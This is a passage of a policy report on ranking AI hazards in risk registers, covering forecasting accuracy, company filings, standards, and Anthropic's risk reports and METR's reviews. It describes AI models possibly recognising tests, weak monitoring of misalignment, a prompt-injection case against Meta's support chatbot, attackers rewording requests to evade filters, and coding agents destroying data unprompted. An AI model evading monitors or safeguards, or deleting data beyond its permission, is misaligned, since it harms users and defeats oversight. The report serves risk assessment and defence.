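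This comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they had already cut 591 species to 92, and nobody has tested the rule on the full set. Their top ten also did far better than the rule. But earlier arrivals are easy to look up, and an AI company could similarly check whether its experts predicted failures better than a list of those that had already happened at other companies.

Many of the warnings came late. Of the 31 arrivals, 17 date from 2013 to 2015. The quagga mussel arrived in October 2014, five months after the list appeared in print. Roy, Bacher and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity*, point out that seven of the top ten species were newly recorded within two years of publication. They offer this as evidence for the method, but it also left officials little time to act. Hulme notes that experts assessing Europe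 as a whole rated the red imported fire ant a high risk, but it had already established itself in Sicily by the time they published.

### A warning that worked

The yellow-legged hornet preys on honeybees and other pollinators. After the 2013 ranking, officials added it to an alert system that let the public report sightings. The first hornet reached Britain in 2016. By the end of 2023, there had been 118 records of the hornet, and teams had destroyed 109 nests. Peyton and colleagues credit the alert system with preventing the hornet from establishing itself.

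If the ranking were scored on which species became established, the hornet would count as a false alarm, although it is probably the ranking's greatest success. Counting arrivals avoids this, because officials mostly acted after the hornet had arrived. A similar score for AI hazards would count attempts and near misses as well as completed harms. Hulme similarly suggests that border inspectors' records of what they intercept could show which invasive species are a growing threat.

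Roy, Rorke and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, repeated the exercise and lowered the American bullfrog's arrival score from 5 to 4 because an EU-wide ban on its sale had closed off the pet trade as a route in. If the bullfrog never arrives, future reviewers can see that the ban may be the reason. The experts also wanted to find out why earlier lists had omitted some species that later arrived, such as the blood cockle.

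The alert system may have made the 2013 list look more accurate than it was, because people search for listed species and may overlook others. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it until 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed. Where possible, the experts who had led the groups in 2013 also judged which species had arrived. Peyton and colleagues defend this as keeping the judgements consistent, but independent judges would have been more convincing.

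### Attention, impact or harm

The Spanish and English studies mostly measure attention, because they count a technology as a success when an agency decides to look at it. The ECRI and WHO lists also direct attention, and the WHO's did so fairly well for coronaviruses. The two small accuracy checks that the 2016 review found come closer to measuring impact on a health system. Only the British species ranking has a large set of outcomes that its authors didn't control, and those outcomes show which species arrived rather than how much harm they did.

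Counting which species arrived is a weak substitute for measuring harm. Ten of the 22 vertebrates on the list arrived, including a skunk and a snapping turtle, but none has established itself. Other species may do damage long after they arrive. Oxford ragwort escaped from a botanic garden in the 1700s and only began to spread in the mid-1900s, so ten years may be too short to judge a list by the harm its species cause.

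The invasive species were also easier to foresee than many AI hazards. All but one of the 31 that arrived already had records from Britain or nearby countries, so the experts were mostly judging which known species would come next. But according to Hulme, more than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had never before established themselves outside their native range, and a search of known invaders would not have found them.

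Of the four AI hazards in this report, destroyed data and voice-clone fraud are most like the species in the top ten, because a company can see them happen elsewhere before they affect its own customers. AI already gives wrong medical advice, but how much harm this does is uncertain, and none of these studies measured that. AI help with a biological weapon has no earlier cases to learn from, so the experts' success with raccoons and mussels gives little reason to trust a panel's estimate of it.

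## How well experts and companies have foreseen AI developments and harms

Researchers have checked the probabilities that forecasting tournaments collected for AI events with a deadline, and the AI risks that companies warned investors about in filings before something went wrong. Most of the tournament questions whose deadlines have passed were about what AI would be able to do, so they provide much more evidence about forecasts of capability than about forecasts of harm.

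### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 169 people forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics over four stages. Some were specialists in these fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The rules rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better.

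By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
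| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, especially the superforecasters. Better language models raised all four results, though, so the four errors are not independent. The forecasters also made their final updates in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The specialists' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster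 change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

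The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An AI company could use them to check its own expert panel. If the panel forecasts how many databases a coding agent will destroy next year, the company could compare that forecast with last year's number and with the number expected if last year's growth continues. Neither rule would help with a biological attack, because both would give a forecast of zero.

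### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. They gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each.

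About a year after that forecast, *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, found by about 10,000 AI agents. The experts had given a 60% chance of a solution by 2040, and one event can't refute that forecast. But the solution came 14 years before that date, which fits the pattern of 2022.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked its panel the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's expectations were higher than nine months earlier. A company that ranks hazards by what models could do when its experts last met should expect similar revisions.

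### From capability to harm

People who underestimated capabilities may also have underestimated harm. A model can't help anyone make a pathogen until it is capable enough in biology, so when capabilities arrive earlier than expected, some hazards become possible earlier too. But the harm also depends on who wants to cause it, what else they need and which safeguards are in place, and a mathematics score doesn't help predict any of these. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so that accuracy doesn't show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust.

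Few forecasts of AI harm can be checked yet. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 132 people considered whether a major cyberattack that used language models in an important way would occur before 2025. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) shows a final forecast of 0.4%, and the answer was no. The forecast was correct, but it is weak evidence of skill because someone who had said 5% would also have expected a "no".

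Forecasts that have yet to resolve differ. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one did happen by then, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, but this is only a rough estimate because the medians come from separate questions.

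| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2031 | About 16% |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 40% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 12.8% to 21.5% for each of the top five risks |
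| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |

Almost any event that met the Metaculus criteria would also meet the panel's, so the Metaculus probability should be lower, but it is more than twice the panel's. Experts in the 2026 Delphi study gave several individual risks about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as the panel gave to any AI-driven event with 50 deaths. Part of the difference arises because the Delphi scale includes intangible harms and some of the Delphi experts added up ordinary losses. The Delphi paper cites the same Metaculus question when it describes its estimates as broadly in line with those of forecasting platforms. But the Metaculus threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the Delphi threshold, so the agreement is poor support for the Delphi figures.

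The panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses will be easier to check, because the FBI publishes a figure for reported losses every year. That figure rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects it to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if progress is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. The 2026 forecasts can be checked soon, but the FBI's figure covers all reported cybercrime, not only crime that used AI.

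The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Vasco Grilo, commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, noted that the Delphi study lacked this comparison. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so it is still unclear how much risk AI adds.

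### What companies told their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used these filings to find out what companies had warned about before an AI incident.

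The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the 24 risk types from the Delphi study. On samples of 100, the models' labels closely matched a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a company's filings from before and after the incident.

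In 852 of the 1,901 incidents (45%), a company involved had disclosed the type of risk beforehand. In another 99 (5%), it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in 950 (50%) it never did. Companies therefore gave no prior warning of that type of risk in 55% of incidents, which is the relevant figure for measuring foresight.

The gaps varied greatly by kind of harm. Companies never disclosed the risk type for 33% of system failures, which include unreliable systems, false information and security flaws. The share was 42% for fraud and manipulation, and between 55% and 64% for privacy, discrimination and unsafe use. It was 98% for harms to society, such as disinformation, a polluted information ecosystem and the centralisation of power.

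A low share doesn't prove that companies failed to foresee these harms. Filings exist to protect investors, so a company might expect its products to spread disinformation but not mention this because the disinformation would cost it little. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is the likelier explanation, but they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 28% of incidents before 2023 and 57% from 2023 on, after ChatGPT's release. The increase may not reflect better foresight, because companies seem to have added risks that were being widely discussed rather than ones they had experienced themselves. More than a quarter of the 972 additions came in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT's release. Only 6% of additions followed an incident of the same type at the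 same company within the previous year.

Many of the warnings were also vague. The researchers checked 94 incidents that they had matched to a disclosure both before and after. In 89, the filing described the harm that occurred, but in 43 of these it did so only in general terms. For example, Microsoft's statement in January 2023 that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which could apply to almost any failure, counted as a warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up.

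The share of risks that companies never disclosed depends on how broadly the researchers define a type of risk. It was 50% when they sorted the risks into 24 types, 42% when they used seven domains instead, and 26% when they counted a warning of any AI harm as disclosure. Requiring a filing to describe the particular kind of system would have raised the share.

The sample leaves out companies that don't file with the commission, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, so the study provides little evidence about voice-clone fraud or biological weapons. Because the study starts from incidents, it can count misses but not false alarms.

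### Warnings and harms by date

The table compares some warnings with later or earlier events. The first three warnings come from company filings.

| Hazard | Warning | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with driver assistance | Tesla, February 2016 | First widely reported death of a driver using Autopilot, May 2016 |
| Biased analysis of faces | Microsoft, August 2018 | Study finds that its software read Black players' faces as more negative than white players', November 2018 |
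| Manipulated AI agents | Meta, January 2026 | Hackers trick Meta's support chatbot into resetting Instagram passwords, April 2026 |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | DeepMind's taxonomy, 2021 (in general terms); MIT's risk list, August 2024 | Death of a Florida teenager, February 2024 |
| AI help with a biological weapon | Delphi study, 2025, among many others | No recorded attack |

The three filings came about three months before the events, but they are examples of successful foresight rather than a typical sample. Warnings may also achieve little. Meta's filing mentioned "prompt injection" (using text to make an AI system disobey its instructions), yet the company's support chatbot was still easy to fool. After the incident, Meta revised its wording without mentioning the incident.

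DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy anticipated emotional dependence by including the danger that people who see a chatbot as human will rely on it too much. *AI Risk Repository* (2024), the MIT list behind the Delphi study, named emotional dependence directly. It drew on 43 earlier classifications, so it was probably not the first to do so. By the time the list appeared, according to a lawsuit that his mother filed in October 2024, a 14-year-old boy had died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot.

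Experts and companies had identified emotional dependence on chatbots as a hazard but gave it little priority. In late 2025, the Delphi experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence, 20th of 24 by severity. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet, Meta and Snap had mostly left this risk from their chatbots out of their filings. The low rank could still be right on a scale that gives most weight to mass deaths, since dependence tends to harm people one at a time.

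Harms that no list named are harder to find because researchers usually sort incidents into an existing list's categories. Allmendinger and colleagues assigned every incident to one of the 24 types, even though 32 incidents harmed animals or other non-human subjects, which have no type of their own. They suggest building a taxonomy from the incidents instead. A company could similarly have staff describe each incident in their own words before choosing a category.

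Other hazards rank high but have little recorded harm. The Delphi experts ranked power centralisation fourth by severity, but it accounts for only 40 of the 1,901 matched incidents, or 2%. Incident databases are badly suited to recording such a gradual change, so the low count is weak evidence against the experts. An AI-assisted biological attack that killed many people would be hard to miss, so the absence of one is better evidence. But most people who gave such an attack a 10% chance would also have expected none by now.

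### What a fair test in 2030 would need

The Delphi estimates run to 2030, and it will be difficult to tell whether they were right because the question was ambiguous. MIT FutureTech, which led the study, asked experts how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years, and had them divide 100 points among the levels. But fraud can cause thousands of negligible losses and several severe ones in the same five years, so more than one level can occur. Dividing the points makes sense only if each expert had one figure in mind, such as the worst single event or the five-year total, and the question didn't specify which.

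The rating for fraud could depend on whether judges add up losses over five years or consider single events. If the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI stayed at their 2025 level, they would total a little over $100 billion in five years, which is catastrophic on the Delphi scale, but no single event would come near that amount. Even the total would be catastrophic only if judges attributed nearly all of it to AI. If they attributed 6% to AI, the share of 2025 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, the loss would be about $6 billion, which is severe.

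The scenarios also make the estimates hard to check. Organisations and governments have already taken further measures specific to AI, so by 2030 nobody will have observed the "business as usual" world that the main estimates describe. The "pragmatic mitigations" estimates may fit better, but without a list of the measures that scenario includes, judges couldn't tell whether it had come about.

Even with perfect definitions, a count of catastrophes would provide little evidence about which risk estimates are accurate. Suppose none happens by 2030. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of none would be 15%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 83%. Five years without a catastrophe would then favour the lower estimate by between five and six to one. But the risks are probably correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the probabilities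 would be 90% and 99%, and the same result would only slightly favour the lower estimate. A single catastrophe could also be counted more than once, because some of the 24 categories overlap.

A better test would use all five levels, since the lower ones will produce more outcomes. It could cover only deaths and direct financial losses, for which data sources can be named in advance. The rules would also have to specify whether totals or single events count, and how to decide whether a harm would have happened without AI. Ideally, the researchers would give the same experts the new definitions now and ask them to restate their forecasts. Otherwise, critics could object in 2030 that the researchers had scored the experts on a question they never answered.

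Precise wording matters when an event nearly meets a forecast's criteria. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order didn't count because the forecast covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

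A panel of judges who hadn't seen the forecasts would need to decide whether intangible outcomes, such as "global democratic collapse", had occurred. Forecasts of what a panel will decide can be misdescribed. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after readers noticed that it had misdescribed answers to such a question.

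The scoring should give credit for being close. One suitable measure is the ranked probability score:

**RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²**

Here *Fₖ* is the forecast probability that the harm is at level *k* or below, and *Oₖ* is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The example below compares a panel's forecast for fraud with a simple baseline drawn from the previous five years.

| All figures invented | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Score if severe | Score if substantial |
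|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 5% | 15% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Baseline | 0% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The baseline would beat the panel if fraud turned out to be severe, and lose if it were only substantial. Averaging the scores over all the risks the judges could assess would show whether the experts had added anything to a record anyone could look up. The baseline might well win, given how the simple rules did in the 2022 tournament.

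## Whether AI risk registers should adopt these methods

Many organisations keep a risk register to satisfy a standard, a law or a customer. The main standards neither prescribe nor rule out Delphi panels, explicit weights or rank intervals.

### What standards and laws require

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The OECD policy database entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists it as voluntary. Under the framework, organisations prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, but they choose the method. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the framework is being revised, and the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2026 Delphi experts put false information among the five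 most severe risks, so a company that relied on the revised text to find its hazards could overlook a severe one.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. It requires a company to assess the likelihood and consequences of its AI risks and prioritise them for treatment, but lets the company choose the method. An auditor could therefore certify a company whose risk matrix ranked the biological weapon last. A related document, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on applying the general risk management standard, ISO 31000, to AI.

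*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that ISO 31000 advises organisations to allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. This can waste money if the largest hazard is hard to reduce, as wrong medical advice was in the first section's example.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, they estimate probability and severity and define tiers to help decide whether the risk is acceptable, but they don't have to rank the four. They must also monitor models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues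 found that the Code doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and which thresholds they use. The EU's broader duty to manage the risks of high-risk systems has been postponed along with the incident reports described earlier.

The British government's National Risk Register ranks sudden events, such as a terrorist attack, on a matrix. It has treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that isn't placed on the matrix. AI could make a biological attack more likely, but the matrix doesn't show how much of the attack's rating is due to AI.

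| Document | Does it call for ranking? | Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Yes | User's choice | Voluntary, under revision |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | User's choice | Voluntary, open to certification |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Yes, as guidance | Based on ISO 31000 | Voluntary |
| EU Code, safety chapter | No, but it requires tiers for each risk | Estimates of probability and severity | Voluntary route to meeting a legal duty |
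| UK National Risk Register | Yes, but not for AI as a chronic risk | Risk matrix | Government publication, no duty on companies |

American guidance may soon favour quantitative estimates of risk. In October 2026, NIST published a draft of *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), which is open for comment until 7 December and explains how risk registers can feed into an organisation-wide risk profile. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. An estimate of expected harm would fit that approach much better than a matrix score of 12.

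### What adoption would add

Recording the method behind a risk rating lets other people find mistakes that the rating alone would not reveal. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic. Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the sample was too small to support much of a conclusion (METR, 2026).

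Common units would also make hazards easier to compare. Anthropic's next report, in August, rated both misalignment and automated research "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A manager with money to reduce only one of these risks couldn't use identical ratings to choose between them, but could use even rough estimates of expected harm.

A panel brings in people who know things the product team doesn't, such as how fraudsters choose their victims. It can also rate hazards that have caused no recorded harm. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen worrying results in trials of biological assistance and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. A panel could consider this evidence, which a ranking based on completed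 attacks would leave out.

### Objections and answers

Critics can reasonably object that the numbers look more exact than they are. Rank intervals and tiers largely address this, provided readers see them. If a table lists hazards from 1 to 12 and gives the intervals in an appendix, most executives will remember the order. The register should show each hazard's tier first and leave out its position within the tier.

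Blind spots that a whole panel shares are harder to deal with. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence despite these ties, but people who move in the same circles may overlook the same things. An organisation can recruit a second panel from elsewhere, but none of these methods can reveal a danger that neither panel has thought of.

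The methods may also be too slow. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its two reviews 97 and 113 days later. A three-round Delphi takes about as long. A company can save time by using the IDEA protocol, which needs only one discussion, and by re-rating a hazard when its capabilities or exposure change. METR's June 2026 progress report favours regular assessments of a whole company over one-off assessments of each model at release. Regular assessments would also spare a company from convening a new panel for every model.

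A ranked list can hide causes that several hazards share. Suppose ten hazards each have a 5% chance of causing a serious incident this year. If they are independent, the chance of three or more incidents is about 1%. If all ten depend on the same monitoring system and cause incidents whenever it fails, and only then, there is a 5% chance of ten incidents at once. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a company in the second case needs a much larger emergency plan. This danger is realistic, since ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. A register is more useful if it also lists shared causes and estimates the harm from each.

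Deliberate misuse differs from accidents because attackers adapt to safeguards. If a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five wordings has a 41% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9⁵). Fraudsters who can't clone voices with one company's tool may switch to another. The panel should therefore estimate the harm that remains after attackers have responded to a safeguard, and the company should pay testers to try to get around it. Even so, estimates for deliberate misuse will go out of date faster than those for accidents.

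Managers can steer scores by choosing the panel, the categories or the weights. Fixing these in advance and keeping every version makes this easier to detect. Other methods have the same weakness, since a company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report, though these may have been improvements.

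### Three alternatives applied to the biological weapon

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards. A developer might decide that if its model can guide novices through difficult laboratory steps, it must add stronger filters and protect the model from theft before release. The developer can then act before an attack happens, without estimating how many people want to carry one out.

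However, a threshold works only if a test can show when a model has crossed it. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August: models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a threshold to work, the company must also keep its promise. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

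A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. For the biological weapon risk, a developer might claim that its model adds little to what textbooks offer, that filters block most of the dangerous help it could give, and that staff would notice an attacker who got past the filters. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a biologist can challenge the claim about textbooks and a security engineer can challenge the one about filters.

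Anthropic's report comes close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment has eight main claims and a list of limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The seventh claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient, may be the hardest to support because it partly concerns dangers nobody has thought of. A safety case also doesn't show whether the company should have spent its time on another hazard.

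A quantitative risk model breaks the harm into steps and multiplies their estimates.

| Step (all figures invented) | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts at a mass-casualty attack in a year | 0.5 |
| Chance that the attackers use the company's model | 20% |
| Chance that they get past its safeguards | 10% |
| Chance that its help turns a failed attack into a successful one | 5% |
| **Yearly chance of an attack that succeeds because of the model** | **0.05%** |

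The result matches the likelihood in the earlier risk matrix, but here people can see how it was calculated. If attackers can reword their requests five times, the probability of the third step rises from 10% to 41%, and the result rises to about 0.2%.

Errors in the steps combine. If each estimate has an uncertainty factor *uᵢ* and the errors are independent and log-normal, the factor for the product is:

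**u = exp(√Σ(ln uᵢ)²)**

If the estimate for each of the four steps could be off by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is a factor of 9, so the range runs from about 0.006% to 0.45%. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because every expert overestimates attackers, the factor is 81. The model still shows which step to study first and how much a better filter would help.

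Thresholds and safety cases can't replace a ranking, because a company first has to decide which hazards deserve them. Both also need some of the methods used for ranking, such as private expert estimates for each step of a risk model.

### What a rating of "low" can hide

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged misalignment risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

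In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess of the risk. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

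The reason for a risk rating affects how long the rating will last. Suppose the risk is the product of the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the chance that it would try, and the chance that safeguards would fail. Suppose also that two companies have the same risk for different reasons.

| All figures invented | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 1% | 50% |
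| It would try | 50% | 1% |
| Safeguards would fail | 20% | 20% |
| **Risk now** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| **Risk if the next model has a 50% chance of being capable** | **5%** | **0.1%** |

Both companies could report their risk as "low" today, but Company A's risk would rise fiftyfold with its next model. METR's reasoning suggests that Anthropic's position was more like Company A's.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a reassuring result less informative. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods give a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. If the methods detect a high risk 90% of the time, a result with no alarm lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 3%. If they detect it 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 16%. A register should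 therefore record both what its tests found and how likely they were to find a problem.

Readers of the public report also had less evidence than METR. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

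Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team since 15 October, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. Outside readers still see much less than the evaluators do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

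The "low" rating may have been right, but a more useful entry would have given a probability range, the main reason for it, the chance that the tests would miss a problem, and the event that would make the rating out of date. The company could publish all of these without revealing how its models work.

### Who needs which methods

A hospital, which mostly buys its AI systems from other companies, can take candidate hazards from ECRI's list and its own near misses. It can then map how staff and patients use each system, as in failure mode and effects analysis but without multiplying scores. AI hazards belong in the hospital's existing register, next to wrong doses and faulty pumps, because the same safety team has to prioritize among them. The hospital has no reason to run a panel on biological weapons, although it needs a plan for treating the victims of an attack.

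A regulator has to compare many organisations, so it benefits most from common definitions and units. It can also require companies to share data and ask the public how to weigh different harms, which a company has less incentive to do. Risk tiers are often enough, because the regulator mainly needs to decide whom to inspect closely. The OCC (2026), an American bank regulator, has given its examiners an illustrative method for sorting banks' uses of what it calls "Super Intelligence" into such tiers.

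A frontier developer needs nearly all of these methods. It can rank common accidents from its own logs, with a small panel to fill gaps in them. For possible catastrophes, it also needs capability thresholds, a safety case, and outside reviewers who can see the evidence. A small firm that builds an app on the developer's model can't do most of this and shouldn't have to, but it should ask the developer for the test results.

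### A minimal procedure

The procedure below is for a company with about a dozen hazards. The staff times are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Step | What the company does | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Defines the products, the period, the harms and the decision that the ranking will inform | 4 person-days |
| Evidence sheets | Writes one page per hazard on incidents, near misses, exposure, reporting probability and test results | 24 person-days |
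| Independent panel | Asks eight people from outside the product teams for private estimates before and after a discussion | 20 person-days |
| Expected harm and tiers | Calculates means and intervals, and groups hazards that it can't separate | 4 person-days |
| Catastrophe rule | Checks every hazard against a fixed threshold, whatever its tier | 3 person-days |
| Logged forecasts | Saves dated forecasts and the rules for judging them | 1 person-day |
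| Yearly score | Compares the forecasts with what happened and with a simple baseline | 6 person-days |

The total is 62 person-days a year, or a little over a quarter of a full-time post. The first ranking would take about seven weeks. At least half of the panel should come from outside the company, and someone other than the head of a product team should run the process.

Suppose a company uses these steps to decide which safeguard to buy for its coding agent. It limits the assessment to data that the agent might destroy without permission next year. All figures in this example are invented.

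The evidence sheet starts from the earlier figures of 60 reports and about 200 cases, with a 30% reporting probability taken from a search of session logs. If use grows fourfold, as forecast earlier, the same rate would produce about 800 cases next year.

The panel expects the next version of the agent to make fewer mistakes. After the discussion, its median estimate is 600 cases, with an 80% range of 240 to 1,500. If the estimate is log-normally distributed, its mean is about 775, because the high values are further from the median than the low ones. At an average loss of $5,000 per case, the expected harm is $3.9 million, with an 80% range of $1.2 million to $7.5 million.

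The median estimate is $3 million for destroyed data, $4 million for voice-clone fraud, and $40 million for wrong medical advice. If all three have the same relative uncertainty, the estimate for fraud is larger than the one for destroyed data in only 61% of draws, so the two share a tier. The estimate for medical advice is larger than either in more than 95% of draws, so it belongs in the tier above.

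The tiers don't determine which safeguard to buy. The deletion safeguard would remove 80% of the harm from destroyed data, or $3.1 million. The best measure against wrong medical advice costs the same but would remove only 5% of that hazard's mean harm of about $52 million, or $2.6 million. The company therefore buys the deletion safeguard.

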